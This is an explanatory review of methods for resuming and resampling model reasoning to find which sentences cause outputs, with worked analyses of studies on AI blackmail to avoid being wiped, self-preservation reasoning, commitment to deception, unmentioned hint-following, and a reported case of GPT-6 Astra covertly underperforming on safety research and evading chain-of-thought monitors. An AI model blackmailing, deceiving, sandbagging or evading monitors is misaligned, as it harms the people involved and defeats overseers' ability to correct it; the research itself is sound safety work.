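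Forced answers can miss the sentence that made the result likely. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analysed a transcript in which a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which led to the correct answer of 19. Rollouts started after that sentence were much more accurate than rollouts started before it. Answers forced right after it showed no such improvement, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

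Forced answers also work only when the outcome fits in a few words, as with multiple-choice questions. But a model may write a blackmail email only after a long series of steps. For most misaligned outputs, the experimenter has to let the model continue.

### Forking tokens

Generation can resume after any token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, where choosing a different likely token greatly changes the text that follows. They started with a text that GPT-3.5 had written by always choosing its most likely token. At every position, they took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent and generated 30 continuations from each. They then used a second language model to extract the final answers and a statistical model to look for positions where the mix of answers changed abruptly.

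They applied this to 30 examples from each of seven tasks. The share of texts with at least one abrupt change was zero for simple puzzles about coin flips, 27 percent for school mathematics, 43 percent for exam questions on many subjects, and 63 percent for puzzles about the last letters of names. In one example, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the token "Mia", after which nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. Other changes were harder to anticipate. In a mathematics problem, the most common final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

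These results come from an older model. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each continuation by its probability, although likely continuations already appear more often in a random sample, so a few very likely continuations could dominate an estimate. According to Bulut, later work by Bigelow and others found that much of the apparent variation from token to token is sampling noise. Abrupt and lasting changes, such as the one at "Mia", are less likely to be noise because many neighbouring positions support them.

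The method is also expensive. Analysing one text took about a million tokens, which cost about two dollars with GPT-3.5. Many later studies work with sentences, which are fewer and easier to interpret than tokens.

### Two ways to score a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues resumed generation from every sentence of 20 chains of thought by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The attempts averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so 100 rollouts per sentence meant about 14,400 rollouts for an average attempt. They excluded from the analysis any sentences after the point where more than 98 percent of rollouts gave the same answer.

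Their simpler score, resampling importance, compares the final answers with and without the original sentence:

$$\text{resampling importance} = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i}) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence. $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the experimenter keeps it, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the model writes a new sentence, $T_i$, in its place. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

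$$D_{\text{KL}}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

In the blackmail example, sentence 3 has a resampling importance of 0.41 and sentence 5 has 0.90, although sentence 3 changed the rate by more points. This is because the divergence gives extra weight to changes that make an outcome almost certain. If all 100 rollouts after sentence 5 had ended in blackmail, the divergence would be infinite unless the counts were adjusted. Du and colleagues add that the divergence doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards the outcome or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. For a yes-or-no outcome such as blackmail, the plain difference in rates is easier to interpret.

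The other score, counterfactual importance, deals with new sentences that repeat the old one. It uses only the rollouts in which the new sentence has a different meaning:

$$\text{counterfactual importance} = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

The choice of comparison can greatly change a sentence's measured effect. Suppose that when the model resumes just before sentence 4, it writes an equivalent sentence in 90 of 100 rollouts, and 54 of those 90 end in blackmail. Of the other ten rollouts, one ends in blackmail. The blackmail rate is therefore 55 percent before sentence 4, and keeping the sentence raises it by only 5 points, to 60 percent. But in the rollouts where the model wrote something different, the rate is 10 percent, so the rise relative to those is 50 points. Sentence 4 may be very important, but it barely shows on the curve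 because the earlier text had already made a sentence like it very likely.

The 50-point figure is uncertain because it depends on ten rollouts. An outcome seen in one of ten rollouts could have a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. Bogdan and colleagues and Du and colleagues both acknowledge this weakness, which is worst for sentences that the model almost always writes. The result also depends on the rule for deciding which sentences differ. Bogdan and colleagues compared sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and set the threshold at the median similarity between original and new sentences. This rule automatically counts about half of all new sentences as different.

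Du and colleagues defend the plain change in rate even when a necessary sentence scores zero. In their example, a model evaluating a logical expression reaches the right answer from any point in its reasoning. A step may be logically necessary, but writing it doesn't change the expected result because the model was going to write it anyway. The change in rate shows when the outcome became more likely, while counterfactual importance shows whether the outcome depended on the sentence's content.

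Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had higher counterfactual importance, measured by resampling, than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. The resampling results were similar for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Calculations mattered most when importance was measured with forced answers. A calculation changes what the model would answer at that moment, but an earlier plan may already have determined that the model would do the calculation.

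People can't reliably find the important sentences by reading. Du and colleagues compare two sentences from the same solution, in each of which the model wrote that it might have made an error. One left the probability of the model's final answer unchanged, and the other raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. They also asked four language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best scored about one ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the rollouts. Training models for the task helped a good deal with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones.

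### Whether attention finds the same sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether attention weights identify the sentences that matter. For each head, they averaged the weights between every pair of sentences and measured how much attention each sentence got from later ones, leaving out its closest neighbours. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences. Heads that did this on one half of the problems also tended to do it on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 most concentrated heads largely favoured the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, against 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

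Receiver heads attended more to sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, which roughly matches the resampling results. Bogdan and colleagues also used rollouts to estimate how much each sentence changed the probability of particular later sentences. In a third method, they blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each later token of the original text.

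| Comparison | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampled effect | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and effect of blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Effect of blocking and resampled effect | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Attention and resampled effect were positively correlated in 18 of the 20 attempts, but the correlation is weak. A rank correlation of 0.22 means one ranking accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. If both measures followed bell curves, a sentence in the top tenth for receiver-head attention would have about an 18 percent chance of being in the top tenth for resampled effect, compared with 10 percent by chance. Someone who used these heads to find the sentence responsible for an output would usually choose the wrong one.

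Random error in the rollouts makes the measured correlation lower than the true one. If half of the variation in the resampled effects were noise, the true correlation would be about 0.31, which is still too low to identify individual causes.

A sentence's position also affects its attention score. Early sentences share attention with fewer others than late sentences do, but late sentences are closer to all the text that follows them, and attention heads tend to give more weight to recent text. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why these effects should cancel out. They excluded the nearest sentences and found no sign that position had invalidated their results, but they did not adjust the scores for it. Position may also affect the resampled scores, so it could make the correlation either too high or too low.

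The weak correlation between blocking and resampling is less surprising, because blocking measures a sentence's direct effect on the predictions, while resampling measures its total effect. Bogdan and colleagues expected the correlation to be stronger at short distances, where fewer other sentences intervene, and it was. But both effects probably fade with distance, which could produce a positive correlation even if the methods identified different sentences as important. Blocking also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

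Disabling the receiver heads had a larger effect. The model solved 64 percent of a set of problems with all 1,920 heads working. With 512 disabled, it solved 28 percent if they were the heads with the most concentrated attention and 37 percent if they were other heads from the same layers. With 256 disabled, the figures were 49 and 53 percent, a gap well within the margin of error. These results suggest that receiver heads are somewhat more important for reasoning than other heads, but they don't establish that the sentences receiver heads attend to determine the answer.

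### Where the jump is and where the cause is

A jump in the curve marks the place where the outcome became likely, given everything before it. The cause may be much earlier. In the blackmail example, the jump comes at sentence 3, which mentions leverage. But the model might never write such a sentence if the prompt didn't say that the manager plans to replace the model. To test this, the experimenter has to change the prompt and regenerate all of the reasoning.

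An early cause can also leave the curve flat. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 anecdotes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Adding a hint about what an expert thought increased the share of answers that agreed with the hint from 37 to 95 percent. It also reduced the share of chains of thought with at least one consequential step from 58 to 15 percent. In most cases the hint had determined the answer before the reasoning began, so searching the reasoning for a decisive sentence would have found nothing.

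There may also be no single decisive sentence. When the same model reached a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, the probability of that answer had risen gradually in 59 percent of cases and suddenly in 24 percent. This may be consistent with the sharp commitment that Scalena and colleagues found, because they measured the answer the model would give immediately. That answer can change in one step when a calculation finishes, even if resumed generation had been growing more likely to reach it for some time.

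The choice of transcripts can also mislead, because investigators usually start with a run that ended badly. The blackmail rate before a sentence is the average of the rates after every sentence the model might write there, weighted by probability, so rises and falls cancel out over all possible runs. In a run that ended in blackmail, the rises outweigh the falls. If the model blackmails in 10 percent of runs, the rate in such a run must climb from 10 to 100 percent. In a harmless run, the probability of a harmless ending only has to climb from 90 to 100 percent. Runs that end in the rarer outcome will therefore tend to contain larger jumps, whatever the model is doing.

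This may explain part of a result in *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), which studied reasoning that ended by agreeing with a user's wrong answer. At an importance threshold of 0.5, at least one highly important sentence appeared in 87 percent of these chains of thought, compared with 13 percent of those that ended correctly. The important sentences were most common between 5 and 15 percent of the way through. The paper concludes that sycophantic reasoning depends on single sentences, while correct reasoning is spread over many. If sycophantic answers were the less common outcome for these questions, some such difference would appear anyway. A fairer comparison would use questions on which both outcomes are about equally common. Bogdan and colleagues came closer to this by choosing problems of intermediate difficulty and taking one correct and one incorrect attempt at each.

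Limits on the length of rollouts can create false jumps too. Bulut resumed the reasoning of two small models on 89 mathematics problems, allowing 1,024 more tokens of reasoning each time. The success rate often jumped partway through, which could be mistaken for a sign that the model had just had an insight. But with a higher limit, one model could solve some of the same problems after keeping only the first 16 tokens of its reasoning. The jump had occurred where the remaining work began to fit within the limit. Bulut therefore compared each prefix with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Of 178 combinations of problem and model, only one met his criteria for a prefix that provided a benefit a fresh start could not. Similarly, if every rollout in a blackmail scenario stops after a fixed number of tokens, the blackmail rate may rise along the transcript simply because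 more rollouts have room to reach the email.

### When the only difference is the draw

Two runs with identical prefixes can end differently. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) demonstrates this with a guessing game. Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run that reached this point had the same text, so the model was in the same state. When he then asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

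The runs were identical until the model sampled its answer, so it can't have made a different secret choice in each one. When Shkolnikov stated a particular secret choice in the prompt, that choice received about 99.9 percent of the answer probability. The models could keep to a choice once it was in the text, but telling them to choose had not led them to make one.

If the model answers 3 in one run and 7 in another from the same prefix, no token in the prefix and no attention weight explains why the answers differ. The prefix explains only the probability of each answer. The same is true of two rollouts resumed from the same point in the blackmail transcript, but only through the first token where they differ.

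Once a choice has been sampled, it can influence what the model writes later. Shkolnikov sampled a choice from the model, added it to the text, and asked again later. The model's preference followed that choice in about 99 percent of cases. Its explanations also followed the choice, although the reasons it gave could not have produced a random draw. A chain of thought may similarly justify something that the model wrote by chance a few sentences earlier.

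Random draws can also make a model look dishonest. In another experiment, Shkolnikov showed the models a factual record and asked a yes-or-no question about it. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. An investigator who finds a single false statement should therefore resume from just before it and check how often it appears. If it appears in 5 percent of rollouts, the prefix made the statement possible but unlikely, and chance explains much of why it appeared in this run.

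### Which models outsiders can resume

Anyone with an open model's weights can cut its text at any token and resume generation from there. With a closed model, this depends on whether the company's interface accepts the beginning of a reply and continues it, a feature known as prefill. Bigelow and colleagues used a completion version of GPT-3.5, which continues whatever text it receives. Rios-Sialer did something similar with a closed chat model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026). He asked for a love story about a nurse and compared continuations from several fixed openings. Openings that made the nurse male led to more stories about same-sex couples than openings that made the nurse female or left the gender unspecified.

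Outsiders can't do this with some newer models. As of August 2026, Anthropic's interface continued an unfinished reply only on models that support prefill, and returned an error on others. A customer of the data platform Databricks, cormierjohn, reported this error with Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*. According to Anthropic's guide from October 2025, even models that support prefill did not allow it when extended thinking was on, so outsiders could not use it to resume from the middle of a chain of thought.

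Outsiders can still cut between messages, because the interface accepts earlier turns of a conversation. An outsider could replay a staged office scenario up to the point where the model receives a particular email, then generate its next reply 100 times. This can show which message changed the rate of blackmail, but not which sentence within the model's reply did. Pasting an unfinished reply into a user's message and asking the model to continue doesn't solve this problem, because the prefix then differs from the one that led to the original output.

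## What resuming has shown about blackmail, deception and hidden hints

The blackmail scenario that researchers have studied most closely by resuming comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and others published with Anthropic in 2025. In the version that Macar and colleagues adapted, the model plays Alex, an AI system that reads and sends email at a consulting firm. The session starts at 4:53 p.m. with a batch of emails, from which the model learns that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., that only he can stop the wipe, and that he is having an affair. The model receives an automated instruction to go through the inbox and reply where needed, but nobody asks it to threaten anyone.

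In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Lynch as saying that he went through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to resort to blackmail, and that each added detail helped make harmful actions look like the only option. The same prompts then worked unchanged on other companies' models.

### Two rates and no intervention

Lynch and his colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 whether the scenario was real or a test. By Lynch's account, it blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it said the situation was a test. This difference doesn't show that believing it was being tested held the model back, because the researchers sorted runs by the model's stated conclusion and didn't control what it believed.

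Such a gap could arise even if the conclusion had no effect. In an invented example with 200 runs, the model notices early in 100 of them that the emails are suspiciously convenient. It blackmails in 4 percent of those runs and calls the scenario a test in 95 of them. In the other 100 runs it notices nothing, blackmails in 58 percent, and calls the scenario real in 95. Overall, the model blackmails in 55 percent of the runs where it concludes "real" and 7 percent of those where it concludes "test", even though within each group the blackmail rate is the same for both conclusions.

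An experimenter could settle the matter by resuming a transcript from just before the model states its conclusion, generating several hundred rollouts, and comparing those that continue with "real" to those that continue with "test". All the rollouts share the text before that point, including any earlier suspicion, so any difference between the two groups would be an effect of what the model wrote next.

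### Ideas that come back after deletion

Macar and colleagues applied resuming to the blackmail scenario with four open reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama Nemotron and DeepSeek families. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the replies into six outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled every sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

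An idea often comes back after the sentence stating it is deleted. If the experimenter cuts the transcript off just before "His affair gives me leverage" and resumes from there, the emails about the affair are still in the prompt, and the model may make the same point four sentences later. Counterfactual importance, the score that uses only rollouts in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning, doesn't account for this because it is calculated without checking whether later sentences restate the idea. By that score, the different kinds of sentences in the blackmail transcripts looked about equally important.

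To deal with returning ideas, the researchers measured a sentence's resilience:

1. Cut the text before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, cut before that sentence and resume again.
4. Stop when no close match appears, or at a fixed limit. The number of rounds the idea survived is its resilience.

They then recalculated importance using only rollouts from which the idea stayed absent:

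$$\text{importance}^{++} = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

As before, $S_i$ is the original sentence, $A_{S_i}$ is the outcome when it stays, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the outcome after resampling. $T_j$ is now any sentence in the new reasoning from position $i$ onwards.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the new measure was also tiny, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, so no outcome's rate can have moved by more than about 4 percentage points. Sentences that stated plans, such as a decision to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, scored higher.

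Values this small need careful interpretation, because two samples of 100 rollouts drawn from the same 50–50 process would differ by about 0.01 by chance. Either the researchers averaged out much of the noise, or many of the outcomes were close to certain, so no sentence could change them much.

The high score for plans has a more serious weakness, because requiring an idea to stay absent selects rollouts by what happens later in them. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts end in blackmail, and all 60 contain a plan to threaten Kyle. The 40 rollouts without such a plan contain no blackmail, so the plan gets a very high score. It would get the same score even if blackmail had already been certain in those 60 rollouts before the model wrote any plan.

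The same selection makes the result on self-preservation more convincing. If talk of survival tended to accompany blackmail for any reason, rollouts without such talk should have contained less blackmail, but they contained almost as much. The labelling rules also favoured finding an effect, because they required GPT-4.1-mini to label plans that emphasised survival as self-preservation. When the researchers inserted extra statements about survival into the reasoning, the blackmail rate again barely changed.

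### Whether the stated motive is only an excuse

Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements justify blackmail after the fact more than they cause it. The measurements are better evidence that the statements have little effect on blackmail than that they justify a decision already made. If the model had decided before writing a statement, the blackmail rate should already be close to 100 percent at that point. But a statement would also score low if the rate were 50 percent both before and after it, so a low score doesn't show that the model had already decided.

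A sentence can also have no effect on the model's behavior even when the motive it states does. Every rollout started from the same prompt, which includes four emails discussing the shutdown. Attention heads can draw on those emails at any later position, so deleting "My primary goal is survival" removes a comment on the threat but not the threat itself. The model's activations may represent the threat as something to prevent, whether or not any sentence says so.

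The researchers accept part of this. They say their null result isn't definitive, because their method can't show what happens inside the model. They also argue that a model working through a complex situation usually has to write its goals down, since a single pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation. That is plausible for a long calculation, but less so for a motive that the model could pick up again from the prompt at every step.

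To test the motive, an experimenter would have to remove the threat to Alex from the prompt and regenerate all the reasoning. If nobody plans to wipe anything, the model has nothing to demand from Kyle, and blackmail might vanish for that reason alone. It would be better to have Kyle plan to wipe some other system, still at 5 o'clock and with the same secret. If the blackmail rate then fell from 60 to 5 percent, the threat to Alex would be a cause of the blackmail, even though the sentences about survival had no effect. If the rate stayed near 60 percent, self-preservation would not be necessary for blackmail in this scenario.

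Even a small drop would be ambiguous, because Lynch found that a threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goals and the developers' were each sufficient alone. The adapted prompt contains both, since Kyle writes that Alex's priorities conflict with the firm's new strategy. The blackmail may therefore have two sufficient causes, so the experimenter would need four versions of the emails: one with both factors, one with each factor alone, and one with neither.

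People have already argued about removing one line of the system prompt, which tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing" its goals. thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls on a test which suggested that the self-preservation depended on this line, and Lynch's reply that the behaviour persists without it. Both could be right if, for example, removing the line lowered the rate from 60 to 20 percent, since the behaviour would persist but much less often.

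### Edits that the model would and would not write

In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues tried to prevent harmful outcomes in the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing by inserting sentences into the model's reasoning. These sentences were expressions of doubt, ethical concerns, mentions of consequences, questions, suggested alternatives or calls to pause.

Some insertions were off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. The researchers wrote these by hand or took them from another model's reasoning or a different run of the same model. For on-policy insertions, they let the model continue from the chosen point many times and kept the continuations that expressed the intended meaning.

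Off-policy insertions mostly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. On-policy ones had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. The researchers also checked how the model responded immediately after each insertion, and repeated this part with mathematics problems:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
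|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Model's own continuation (on-policy) | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as other sentences, but on-policy sentences changed its plan only slightly more often. In mathematics, it ignored on-policy sentences most often. The advantage of on-policy sentences depends on the task, perhaps because a correction to a calculation makes sense wherever it comes from.

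Prompting a model to reconsider its plan can lead it to a worse one. In one example, the model was considering the passcode that Kyle needed for the wipe. After the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?", the model turned to using his affair against him.

An on-policy edit estimates how much the model's own doubts matter when they occur, while an off-policy edit estimates what would happen if somebody inserted a doubt. A developer who wants to interrupt a harmful plan needs the second estimate. Weak results from handwritten edits show that such interruptions often fail, but they don't show that the model's own doubts are unimportant.

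### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

A model that takes its answer from a hint may never mention the hint. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They ran each version 100 times and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

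They then cut this reasoning off after each sentence, pasted the text up to that point under the same question without the hint, and generated 100 rollouts. Since the hint is gone, any remaining bias towards its answer must come from the pasted text. This isolates the part of the hint's effect that passes through the reasoning.

The share of rollouts ending in the hinted answer rose, usually gradually, as the researchers pasted in more sentences. Some rise was inevitable because every chain of thought they chose ended in that answer, but the gradual pattern suggests that the hint influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", as opposed to a false justification for an answer the model has already chosen. They also point out that hints usually don't change the answer, which would be odd if the model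 simply adopted the hinted answer.

This can be reconciled with the experiment by Du and colleagues, where most curves had no decisive sentence because a hint about an expert's opinion largely settled the answer from the start. They left the hint in the prompt while they resumed, and a strong hint can keep the rate high throughout, even if the reasoning only gradually comes to carry the hint's influence. The transplant reveals this change because it removes the hint. To find out how much of the gradual rise is specific to hints, researchers could transplant reasoning from runs that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

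When a bias builds up like this, no single token in the reasoning is responsible for the answer. Suppose the share of hinted answers climbs from 20 to 80 percent over 40 sentences. The average sentence adds 1.5 points, and an experimenter would need about 8,500 rollouts at each cut to measure that increase to within 1.5 points. Removing any one sentence would change little, because the other 39 also raise the share. The hint in the prompt is still a cause of the answer, since adding it changed the share of hinted answers, but its influence can reach the answer through dozens of unremarkable sentences that don't mention it.

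Part of a hint's influence may come from words the model leaves out. In the chains of thought the researchers studied, the token "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint. An attention heatmap only shows tokens that are in the text, so it can't show the missing ones.

Researchers can measure effects this small by pooling similar sentences from many runs. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, and gave it each résumé under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. They generated 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and name, resumed once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. For one résumé, noting that the question was only whether to interview raised the acceptance rate by 7.5 percentage points. For another, noting that the candidate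 was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Most other effects were smaller.

Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a white man, with a correlation of 0.25. In a regression, the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the names' effect, but this estimate came from correlations, not from resuming. Correlations in the résumé experiment could be misleading. Runs containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99 percent of the time, but writing the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

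### Locating the commitment to deceive

The blackmail experiments used one scenario and a small number of transcripts. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, applied resuming on a much larger scale, to about 100,000 chains of thought from four open models. They built five settings in which deception pays:

- a card game in which players can lie about the cards they put down
- a maze guide who earns more when the other player takes longer
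- a financial adviser whose highest commission comes from the worst investment
- a car seller who knows about hidden defects
- a job candidate who can invent a better offer from another employer

A program labels each action as deceptive or not by comparing it with the true state of the game. For example, a claim about cards is deceptive if it doesn't match the cards played. From each starting state, the researchers kept one honest run and one deceptive run.

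Resuming from every sentence would have taken too much compute, so the researchers searched for where the deception rate rose most. In a deceptive run, they first looked for an early point from which more than half of 50 rollouts were deceptive. They then repeatedly tested the midpoint of whichever stretch contained the largest rise. This took about 14 or 15 cuts per run, and the whole project generated about 91.5 billion tokens. They called a sentence a commitment juncture if it changed the deception rate by more than 30 percentage points in either direction.

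| Model | Deceptive runs with a jump towards deception | Honest runs with a jump towards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

On average, the first jump towards deception came between 57 and 67 percent of the way through the reasoning. But in three of the four models, most deceptive runs had no such jump. The share with a jump ranged across settings from 2 percent for Qwen-14B as a job candidate to 82 percent for Qwen-7B as a maze guide. Chance alone could produce a jump in roughly 2 percent of runs, since the 30-point threshold is about three standard errors and each run has some 14 comparisons.

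The differences between models may partly reflect how often each one deceives, because runs that end in the rarer outcome tend to contain larger jumps. We would expect a model that usually deceives in these settings to show few jumps towards deception and many towards honesty, as GPT-OSS-20B does. Comparing runs with similar starting rates of deception would show whether the models differ in other ways.

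Merrill and Srivastava checked the junctures with paid annotators, five for each of 100 examples. A majority predicted deception in 26 percent of cases when they saw the reasoning just before a juncture, and in 79 percent when the excerpt included the juncture. In a second task, the annotators marked the sentence where the decision became clear. In about a third of responses they said there was no such sentence, but when a majority picked one, it matched the detected juncture 97 percent of the time.

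This agreement confirms that many junctures are recognisable decisions, such as concluding that the adviser should recommend the high-commission product. But those sentences may not be the origin of the deception, because they may only state what the incentives in the prompt had already made likely.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to misaligned outputs. The prompts never order the model to deceive, but they tell it to maximise its commission or keep the other player in the maze, and they list the deceptive action among the options. In the card game, lying is part of the rules, so a model that bluffs is doing what the developer wants. A model that lies to its own user without such prompting might reach that decision differently.

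### What attention does at a juncture

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava also tried to predict the junctures from attention weights. At the end of each sentence, they measured how the model divided its attention between the current sentence and earlier text, how concentrated that attention was, and how both had changed since earlier sentences. They trained a classifier on these measurements from four settings and tested it on the fifth.

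Each classifier's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen juncture higher than a randomly chosen ordinary sentence. Guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers given only the words scored between 0.47 and 0.54, those given attention features scored between 0.64 and 0.73, and those given the model's final-layer activations did about as well as those given attention features. Signs of commitment in attention therefore carry over to new settings better than vocabulary does. The accuracy is still modest. If the scores followed bell curves, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.73 that caught half the junctures would also flag about one in five ordinary sentences.

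The most useful features measured shifts in where attention went. In one card-game example, attention at the juncture shifted towards the most recent text, especially the sentence just before. Across many card-game runs, the current sentence also tended to gain attention relative to the three before it. A heatmap drawn at the juncture would therefore highlight what the model had just written, while the rules that make lying profitable appear much earlier in the text. The shift in attention helps identify when the model commits to a decision, but the most highlighted tokens don't explain the reason for it.

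To look for a mechanism, the researchers intervened on the attention heads. They took an honest and a deceptive sentence that continued the same reasoning, copied the outputs of selected heads from the honest version into the deceptive one, and measured how much less likely the deceptive sentence became. They chose the heads on the card game, and the sets were small, from 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8 to 8.3 percent of each model's total. The table gives the average fall in the probability of each token of the deceptive sentence in the other settings:

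| Model | Selected heads, honest source | Selected heads, unrelated deceptive source | Random heads, honest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53% | 19% | 13% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48% | 21% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 31% | 21% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 69% | 29% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, but it is less clear that they carry information about honesty. In GPT-OSS-20B, copying in activations from unrelated deceptive sentences had nearly as large an effect as copying in honest ones. The comparison also favored the honest activations, because they came from the same reasoning as the sentence under test, while the deceptive ones came from other runs. A fairer control would use a differently worded deceptive sentence that continues the same reasoning.

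Sentence probability is a very sensitive measure. Halving the probability of each token makes a 15-token sentence about 33,000 times less likely, yet the model could still deceive using different wording. Merrill and Srivastava therefore also tested Qwen-7B's behaviour. They added a direction computed from the difference between honest and deceptive activations to the selected heads while the model generated its next 50 tokens. Over ten high-risk prefixes per setting, the deception rate fell from 63 to 52 percent on average. That is a smaller effect than the sentence probabilities suggest, although the model could return to deception after the 50 tokens.

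### Decisions that never reach the text

Resuming can trace an outcome only to pieces of text. If a model settles on a harmful action while processing the prompt and no later sentence reflects this, the curve is high from the first cut and stays flat. This limit matters more as chains of thought become less informative. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card of GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. According to the card, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

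OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that such models could evade monitors that read the chain of thought, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to do so. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid coded reasoning in ordinary text. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades these monitors better in some tests, according to the system card discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

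Astra has also misbehaved without being told to hide its reasons. OpenAI's researchers noticed that it invented obstacles and abandoned working solutions on safety research tasks. thezvi quotes them in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* as saying that the chain of thought in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform. They found a cause by changing the prompt. On otherwise matched coding tasks, Astra met about 16 percent of the hidden marking criteria when the prompt presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10 percent when it presented the work as safety research. This comparison measures the total effect of the framing, whether or not the reasoning mentions it. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out how the framing lowers the score when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

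## Activation patching and attention blocking, step by step

A prompt can change what a model does even if no sentence of its reasoning reflects the change. The influence must then pass through the network's activations, the vectors it computes at each position while it processes the text. In activation patching, researchers overwrite an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run and measure how the output changes. In attention blocking, they stop one position from attending to another and again measure the change in output.

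### A stored run and a patched run

Patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying in activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the network process the landmark, while copying them from a run on an Italian version of the original prompt shows which parts process the language. The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment tests, because patching can only detect the effects of differences between the two prompts.

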